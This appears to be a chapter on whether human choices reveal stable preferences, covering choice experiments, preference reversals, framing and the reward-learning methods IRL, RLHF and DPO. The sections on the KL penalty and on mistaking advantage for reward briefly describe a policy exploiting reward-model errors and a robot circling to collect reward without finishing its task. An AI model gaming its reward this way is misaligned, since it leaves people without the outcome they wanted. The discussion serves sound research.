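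Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a trial session and selected eight who leaned this way. Each then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. One picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. Another student described his method in almost the terms Tversky had predicted. Asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

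Random error around one fixed utility function can explain such a cycle only as chance variation in the sample. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that preferences that change but are always transitive can produce one. In their example, an academic meets her student at whichever place is closest to that day's class. She ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, so her choices form a cycle even though her ranking on any given day is transitive.

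Their model still rules some things out. Whenever her ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, which leads to the condition

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The academic only just satisfies this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% breaks it, although he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. The choices of Tversky's student also break it, since the figures for a over d, d over e and a over e give 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each figure comes from only 20 choices, so a test has to allow for chance.

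Regenwetter and colleagues applied such a test to 107 datasets that pooled choices across participants. Twelve broke the condition, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They concluded that the wider evidence from people and animals, including repeated choices by individuals, is mostly consistent with transitive preferences. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis in which Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, though it did not include the changing-rankings model.

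This defence of transitivity gives up the single fixed utility function. A logit fitted to the academic's choices would give all three places the same score, because she chooses each in half its comparisons, and would predict even odds for every pair. Her aim of a short walk is stable, but a learner could discover it only by recording the day of each choice. Some reward learning methods drop the single score and allow cycles. The changing-rankings account has a further weakness for Tversky's students, because the student who explained his choices described a rule for comparing gambles, not a change in what he wanted.

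### The same question three times in a row

If varied answers are only errors or changes of mind, they should become rarer when people know they are answering the same question again. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles, who chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part, the experimenters repeated questions far apart and without warning. In another, they told students in advance that each question would come three times in a row. Only one randomly drawn round from these two parts counted for payment, so students could not collect a portfolio of lotteries by varying their answers.

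When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question, and 71% did so even when the repeats came in a row. Almost all the variation came from questions where neither option was obviously better, such as a choice between equal chances of 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens and equal chances of 19, 32, 38 or 86. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had changed their answers when the repeats came in a row said they had done it deliberately, often to hedge. Some students (29%) gave up a token, worth five cents, at least once to let a coin decide. Someone who maximises expected utility would never do that, because a coin toss between two lotteries can't be better than the better lottery.

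Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that ordinary error predicts most of this pattern. The questions with no obvious winner were also those where the lotteries were closest in value. The lotteries in these questions differed in expected value by at most 7.25 tokens, compared with at least 15 in the questions that Agranov and Ortoleva classed as easy. In the Zurich experiment, students gave mixed answers in 18.79% of cases, more often when the lotteries' estimated utilities were close. The students could also choose an exact mixture of the two lotteries, such as three parts to one, but these mixtures did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. In a further experiment, participants paid for a coin flip only 4.5% of the times it was available.

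Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when the opportunity is obvious, but deny that this explains inconsistency in ordinary experiments, where repeated choices are far apart. Closeness in value may not fully explain the inconsistency either. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and linked it to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, rather than to task difficulty.

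### What the error stands for

Suppose again that a woman picks A over B 75% of the time. The logit model gives a utility difference of ln 3 whatever the reason her choices vary, but that reason determines what the difference means and what a system acting for her should do.

| Why her answers vary | What ln 3 reflects | What would suit her |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers A but sometimes makes a mistake | How much better A is for her, relative to her errors | A every time |
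| Her tastes change between occasions | How often she prefers A | Whichever she prefers that day |
| She is indifferent | A habit of picking A | Either |
| She mixes deliberately | The mixture she wants | Some of each |

In psychology, Roger Ratcliff's drift diffusion model describes in detail how mistakes could arise. A person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, b for A or −b for B. Each moment adds α·d to the total on average, where α is the rate at which she picks up the true difference d. In the continuous version, with noise of unit variance, she chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2αbd)), which is the logit again. A more patient person sets a higher threshold and makes fewer mistakes, so a logit fitted to her choices would make her preferences look stronger.

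Changing tastes may involve no mistakes, as with the academic and her three meeting places. The same 75% can also come from a group in which three quarters of the people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Pooled data can't show whether people differ in this way or whether each person sometimes picks A and sometimes B.

Indifference is easier to test. If we add a small bonus to B, someone who was exactly indifferent between A and B should then choose B every time. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that indifference can't explain their results, because exact ties should be rare and their students varied their answers often. Someone who can't compare A and B might keep wavering despite the bonus. The logit model treats her as if the two options were worth nearly the same to her, when she may have no ranking of them at all.

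Deliberate mixing departs furthest from the original model because the variation is part of what the person wants. A system that always chooses A for her removes that variation and leaves her worse off by her own standards.

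## How reward learning infers what people want

Reward learning applies the logit model to demonstrations and comparisons of behaviour, while economists apply it to choices between journeys or between lotteries. Early reward learning methods made the stricter assumption that people make no errors.

### Learning from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a person's behaviour and infers a reward function that would make that behaviour the best available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Arora and Doshi (2018) define IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, so they take the reward function to represent what the person wants.

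Suppose we know P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let V(s) be the discounted reward the person can expect from state s if she carries on as she has been doing. As Oh shows in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, her policy is optimal if her action a* in every state s satisfies

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every other action a,

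where each sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, no other action leads to a better future on average.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test. V is then zero in every state, so both sides are zero and any behaviour is optimal. Fischer (2012) notes that any other constant reward has the same effect, at least in a task that never ends.

Less trivial rewards can also fit a person's behaviour while misdescribing what she wants. The delivery robot's short path reaches the customer with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a ditch, while its long path always reaches the customer but takes a second step. A person steers the robot down the long path. If her reward is x for a delivery and y for the ditch, with γ at 0.8 as before, the long path is at least as good when 0.8x ≥ 0.9x + 0.1y, or y ≤ −x. The original rewards of 10 and −20 satisfy this, but so do −10 and 0, which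 describe someone who dislikes deliveries and takes the long path to delay this one.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which can be found by linear programming. This excludes the zero reward but doesn't guarantee a sensible one. If we limit the robot's rewards to between −10 and 10, the long path has the largest advantage when the delivery and the ditch are both worth −10. We would need to watch the person in other situations, such as right outside the customer's door, to find out that she wants the parcel to arrive.

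Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) showed that a machine can imitate an expert well without resolving this ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. If the machine's driving produces the same expected amount of each feature as the expert's, it earns the same return, whatever the weights are. They proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it may never recover her reward function. But a machine that doesn't know the weights can't work out how she would drive on a new road that forced her to trade speed against distance differently.

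### Allowing for mistakes

People seldom act perfectly. If a driver makes a single wrong turn, there may be no reward function that makes all of the driver's actions optimal, except trivial ones such as a reward of zero everywhere.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave every possible course of action a probability. Many distributions reproduce the driver's average features. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, to avoid assuming anything about her beyond what the data show.

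Write τ for a course of action and f(τ) for the total amount of each feature in it. We maximise the entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), while requiring the average features to match hers. The standard method gives each feature a multiplier θ and shows that log P(τ) must equal θ·f(τ) plus a constant. Therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as the weights of a reward function, so θ·f(τ) is the return. If one route has a return of −3 and another −5, the driver takes the first e² times as often as the second, or about 7.4 times.

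This formula works when each action has a certain result. When chance plays a part, the entropy of a whole course of action includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the person. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. A later version by Ziebart therefore counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. It leads to a rule for each action, which in its general form is

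P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the value of what she can expect afterwards, and β measures how sensitive she is to differences in value. This is Boltzmann rationality, and it is Luce's rule with β·Q as the utility. In Ziebart's version, β is 1 and Q allows for the fact that her later choices will vary too.

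With the original rewards, the robot's long path is worth 8 and its short path 7. A person with β = 1 steers it down the long path 73% of the time. At β = 0.1 she does so 52% of the time, which is almost random, and at β = 5, 99% of the time.

The zero reward no longer fits every pattern of choices, because it implies that she chooses at random. But much of the ambiguity remains. If she takes the long path 73% of the time and we assume β = 1, then x + y must equal −10. Rewards of 10 and −20 satisfy this, and so do −10 and 0. Under Boltzmann rationality, we can therefore infer how much better the long path is for her, but not which values of x and y make it better.

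The same rule describes a person who never makes mistakes but earns a bonus for varying her actions. Gleave and Toyer use this bonus to model random mistakes. Taken literally, it implies that she wants variety, like the students who hedged between lotteries on purpose.

Researchers later combined maximum-entropy IRL with neural networks and used it to control simulated robots. A rival approach, Bayesian IRL, assigns a probability to every reward function that fits the behaviour. This makes the ambiguity explicit, but Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that it had worked only in fairly simple environments. Chatbot developers used RLHF instead of either approach. Lambert and colleagues remark that the RLHF literature rarely mentions IRL, although both infer a reward function from what people do. RLHF kept the exponential choice rule but applies it to people's judgements of behaviour instead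 of the behaviour itself.

### Learning from comparisons

Saying which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a perfect one. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised learning from comparisons in 2017, in work where people judged pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, brought the method to prominence in language models in 2022. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still described the same sequence of steps as the standard framework.

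Developers take a language model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. The result is the reference policy, π_ref. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask annotators which answer in each pair is better.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. This preference alone does not show whether the user cared about the correct name, the extra detail or the advice to check. A reward model trained only on such preferences needs many other comparisons to tell these reasons apart.

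The next step is to fit the reward model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. Developers look for the scores that minimise the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over all n comparisons. This is the same as choosing the scores that make the observed judgements most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

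If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives this judgement a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite judgement. Judgements the model rated improbable therefore change the scores most, even if they were careless clicks.

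The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Developers usually train the whole network. If they trained only the new layer, they would be fitting a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

Finally, developers train the chatbot's policy π to produce answers that score well. If they maximised the score alone, the policy could drift far from normal text and exploit errors in the reward model. They therefore subtract a penalty and maximise, on average over prompts,

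E[r(x, y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

From here on, τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more of the answers that π_ref would rarely give. Many developers do this training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also limits how much the policy can change in each update.

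This penalty has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check this by rewriting the objective for prompt x as τ·log Z(x) − τ·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and the reward model scores A higher by 1. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.5, the trained policy gives A about 65% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. But a difference of 1 means annotators prefer A in only 73% of comparisons. The weaker penalty almost eliminates B, which is right if the other 27% of judgements were mistakes, but not if they came from people who wanted B.

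### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shortcut in 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution in reverse. If we take logarithms and solve for the reward, we get

r(x, y) = τ·log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ·log Z(x).

The trained policy encodes the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. An answer has a high reward if the trained policy gives it more often than the reference policy does.

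The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The unknown term τ·log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. We can therefore replace r in the earlier loss and train π directly:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(τ·log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − τ·log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

In the example with τ = 0.5, the policy raised the probability of A from 20% to 65% and lowered that of B from 80% to 35%. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is about 1.18 for A and −0.83 for B. These differ by about 2, and multiplying by τ gives the reward difference of 1.

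DPO simplifies training but still assumes that the annotator has a fixed score for each answer and chooses between answers with logistic error. Developers use the penalty to limit how far training changes the chatbot, and it doesn't describe the annotator.

Liu and colleagues treat DPO as the leading alternative to the two-stage method in 2026. They also describe newer extensions in which AI systems give the feedback or a program checks whether an answer is correct. Using a program to check answers avoids the question of what people prefer, but only for tasks where correctness is all that matters.

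### What people judge when they compare behaviour

When a person compares two clips of a robot, she might judge what happened during each clip or how sensibly the robot acted. Most researchers have assumed that she judges the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. They model the probability that she prefers the first clip as σ(G₁ − G₂), where G₁ and G₂ are the partial returns of the two clips and σ is the logistic function.

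Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge regret, which is how much the robot lost by not acting as well as possible. Let V*(s) be the best return available from state s. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (G + V*(end)),

and the probability that she prefers the first clip is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

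Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1, so the optimal value of its starting state, V*(start), is −5. In one clip the robot takes 3 steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes 3 steps away.

| Clip | Partial return | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps towards the goal | −3 | −2 | −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0 |
| 3 steps away from the goal | −3 | −8 | −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6 |

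The partial returns tie, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer each clip 50% of the time. The regrets differ by 6, so the regret model predicts that they will prefer the clip of the robot approaching the goal 99.8% of the time. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

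When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model uses the expected result of each action instead of its actual result. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and the safe option pays nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so a person who judges by regret would prefer a clip of someone gambling and losing to a clip of someone playing safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. If so, the wording partly determines what a comparison measures.

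To test the two models, the researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and ordinary moves cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared between 40 and 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

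The average loss on judgements outside the training data was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing at even odds. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual judgements well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 corresponds to about 54%. Part of the remaining loss comes from participants who called two clips the same, because those answers each give a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

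Where the clips started and ended also affected people's preferences. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, with a correlation of at least 0.3. The researchers could compare the models directly because they had taught everyone the same rewards. The experiment therefore tests how people judge clips once they have a known goal, not whether they already have a fixed reward function of their own.

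The regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model when each learned from a few dozen judgements. With about 180 or more, both always did, so the choice of model may not matter to developers with plenty of data.

### What happens when the model is wrong

If people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return, training recovers the optimal advantage of each action, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The developers then mistake this advantage for the reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*).

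In the example with the goal 5 steps away, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, since the robot wastes that step and needs another to return. If we use the advantages as rewards, heading for the goal is still best. Learning is also faster, because each step's reward already shows whether the step was good. This may explain why the partial return model works so well in practice despite fitting people's judgements poorly.

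The mistake can still do harm. When all clips are equally long, adding the same number to the score of every step doesn't change any comparison, so the data can't determine that number. Suppose training happens to add 1.5, which raises the score of a step towards the goal from 0 to 1.5 and a step away from −2 to −0.5. The robot then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can do this forever without reaching the goal. If training instead subtracts a large enough number, the robot may end a task too soon.

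In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared two methods, treating the learned numbers as rewards and taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method did better from whether the robot could gain by going in circles and whether the best policy finished the task. Training on clips that continue after the task ends, with zero reward for each further step, reduced but did not remove the problem.

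An advantage also depends on the surroundings, even when the reward does not. If a bridge on the robot's route closes, a step towards it is no longer good, but the step keeps its learned score of 0, so the robot would still take it. With the true reward of −1 per step, the robot could plan a new route. People's judgements about what to do in one setting can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to what they want in another.

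Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as if the conversation ended after each reply, even when it continues for many turns. This makes little sense if the score measures only the immediate reward, because a clarifying question, for example, gives the user nothing yet. If annotators judge by regret, the score measures how good a reply is as the next move, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right policy for the whole conversation. Both interpretations of the score use the same code.

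### Reward as a summary of judgements

Developers can use all these methods without believing that a reward function exists in anyone's mind. Lambert and colleagues use the term "reward model" because the fitted function serves as a target for training, not as an accurate representation of human values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economics, where the aim is usually to infer what drives people's choices, with reinforcement learning, where the aim is to act well. On this reading, a reward is only a summary of judgements, which a developer can find useful even while accepting that people construct their preferences.

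Even on the modest reading, the summary has to stay accurate in new cases. Training pushes a chatbot towards answers that score higher than those the annotators compared, and users ask questions the annotators never saw. If annotators would have judged differently with another wording or another pair of answers, the scores partly reflect how the developers collected the data. A developer who wants to rely on the scores in new cases needs evidence that the judgements would stay the same, even if she has no view about latent utility.

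### What each method assumes about the person

Interpreted as accounts of what people want, the methods make these assumptions:

- IRL without errors: she has a fixed reward function, understands how her actions affect the world, and always takes the best action.
- Maximum-entropy IRL and Boltzmann rationality: she has a fixed reward function and takes better actions more often, and the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their value.
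- RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model: she has a fixed score for each answer to a prompt, and her chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in scores. If developers pool the data, all annotators share the same scores.
- DPO: the same as RLHF, because only the training method changes.
- Partial return: she adds up the rewards within a clip and ignores where it starts and where it leads.
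- Regret: she can recognise the best course of action and judges a clip by how far it falls short.

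## Preferences that depend on how the question is asked

In 1995, Slovic argued that when options are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, people construct their preferences while deciding rather than reading them off a "master list". Their judgements might therefore change if the question were worded differently or a different method were used.

This claim has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a person has stable underlying values, such as how much she minds risk, and computes an answer from them when someone asks what she prefers. This is like multiplying 17 by 24, where few people have memorised the product but everyone who works it out correctly gets 408. She may contradict herself because she takes different shortcuts for different questions, but her underlying values stay the same. In the strong form, there are often no stable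 values to compute from. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggested that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized". Simon (2008) also reports the view that preferences are "invented rather than found".

A reward learner that modelled the shortcuts correctly could recover the values behind them if the weak form is true, but it would have no values to recover if the strong form is true.

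### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The woman who chose bet A but set a higher price on bet B showed a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had predicted this pattern before they observed it in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Their earlier work suggested that people focus mostly on the chances of winning or losing when they choose between bets, and mostly on the amounts of money when they price them. They therefore paired bets that offered a likely but modest win (P bets, like A) with bets that offered a less likely but larger one ($ bets, like B). One P bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its partner offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets paid almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

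In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the imaginary bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students' average strength of preference was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 4, so most were not indifferent between the bets.

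| Share of all answers | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random error around a single ranking could produce these figures. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and that choices and prices each misreport the true ranking at some fixed rate. Call the four shares a and b in the top row, and c and d in the bottom row. Whatever the two error rates are, it follows that

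p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

The right-hand side comes to about 0.29, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. This rules out errors that are equally likely in both directions, but not errors that are more likely in one direction. A sensible price for the P bet can't exceed $4, while a price for the $ bet could be anything up to $16, so careless pricing would tend to favour the $ bet.

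Students made fewer reversals when they priced the bets as buyers than when they priced them as sellers. Sellers' prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value. When 66 other students named the most they would pay to buy such bets, their prices were close to expected value. Even so, 46 of the 66 made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

The third experiment made carelessness a less likely explanation. In it, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. Each student answered every question three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the third time. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, he sold the bet at that amount, and otherwise he played it. Too high a price could therefore lose him a good sale, and too low a price could force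 a bad one. Six students reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, and another five did so sometimes.

The experimenter then tried to persuade these eleven students to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after he showed them how he could use them as a money pump. With the woman's bets, for example, he could sell her B for $5, let her swap it for A, and buy A back for $4. The remaining two refused to change anything. One student explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the size of the prize when pricing, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

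In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same behaviour among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the P bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The $ bet offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% set a higher price on the $ bet. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher, so for this pair, knowing which bet a gambler chose barely helped predict which one he would price higher.

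### Economists try to remove the effect

David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible explanations that would make reversals irrelevant to economists, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to test them. In one pair of bets, the first gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, and the second gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

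Across all the pairs of bets, students on a flat fee reversed in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the P bet, and students who played for real money reversed in 70%. Real stakes hadn't removed the effect, though these rates don't show that money makes people less consistent, since different people may choose the P bet when the stakes are real. Grether and Plott wrote that the effect seemed to suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of each participant, and still found many reversals.

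Some theorists tried to keep transitivity by giving up the independence axiom instead. Random offers give people a reason to price honestly only if they evaluate the whole procedure as expected utility theory says they should, so their prices might not match their ranking of the bets, even if that ranking is transitive. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem in their 1990 experiment by using prices only to decide which of two bets a participant would play, and they still found the usual reversals.

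They also separated intransitive preferences from bad prices by offering people a sum of money between their two prices. The woman who priced A at $4 and B at $5 would also choose between A and $4.50, and between B and $4.50.

| Her choices | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| B over $4.50, and $4.50 over A | Her choices form a cycle |
| $4.50 over either bet | She overpriced B |
| Either bet over $4.50 | She underpriced A |
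| A over $4.50, and $4.50 over B | She overpriced B and underpriced A |

Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. Nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

The researchers think reversals happen because a question draws attention to whatever is expressed in the same units as the answer. Someone who has to name a price in dollars starts from the prize in dollars and doesn't adjust enough for the odds. If so, reversals should be less common when the prizes aren't money. They fell from 41% to 24% when Slovic, Griffin and Tversky offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass. Reversals should also appear without any risk, as long as one feature of the options is an amount of money. When people compared $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

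Choices are also biased towards the option that is better on the most important feature. In an experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, one road safety programme would hold casualties to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would hold them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the first. Other groups saw the problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who said they would be equally good if the first cost $30 million must prefer the second when the first costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the answers favoured the first programme.

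### Framing

The best-known test of description invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

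In a logit model, moving a choice from 22% to 72% takes a change of about 2.2 in the difference in utility. That is as large as the difference between two options when people pick the better one 90% of the time. A defender of latent utility could say that the wording only sways people who are close to indifferent, but it would need a large effect on them to produce this shift.

In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. It found a standardised effect of about 0.6, compared with 1.1 in the original, so the effect seems to be real but only about half as large.

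The psychologist David Mandel questioned whether the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, while "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version. The effect disappeared in Mandel's experiments when he added the word "exactly". But Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found framing effects in 2016 after removing the ambiguity, so differences in interpretation may explain only part of the effect.

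### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Reversals and framing effects change which of two options people prefer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) studied how people arrive at a price in the first place. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for it. Some of these answers led to real sales.

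Students whose last two Social Security digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16, although the digits had nothing to do with the keyboard's value. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know how similar products ranked without knowing what any of them was worth in dollars.

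Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If her digits are 25, she could say either yes or no to paying $25 for the ordinary wine. If she says yes, she has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. A person who remembers her earlier choices and fits new ones to them could pass a test such as GARP, even if her first choice was arbitrary.

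In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. People asked about 50 cents demanded an average of 59.6 cents, and those asked about 10 cents demanded 39.8 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap between the groups did not close as they heard more of the noise. Unfamiliarity with the noise can't easily explain the gap, because everyone had heard it before naming a price.

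In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then offered to pay for the reading, the second asked to be paid, and both named larger sums for longer readings. The opening question affected whether students treated the experience as good or bad, as well as how much it was worth to them.

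Later experiments found weaker effects on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used the social security method and found very little effect with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with the noise and found a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant. Bergman and colleagues (2010) did reproduce the effect on the prices of goods, though it was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. An arbitrary number can probably move some prices, but it is unlikely to triple them.

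### Defending a choice one didn't make

People also seem to construct some of the reasons they give. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

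Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than about a quarter. Many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man mentioned the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness, and researchers have since looked for it among annotators.

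The original choice may still have come from a stable preference. A participant could like one face better, forget which it was, and then invent a reason for liking the one in his hand. The experiment is stronger evidence against trusting people's explanations than against trusting their choices.

### From unstable answers to missing values

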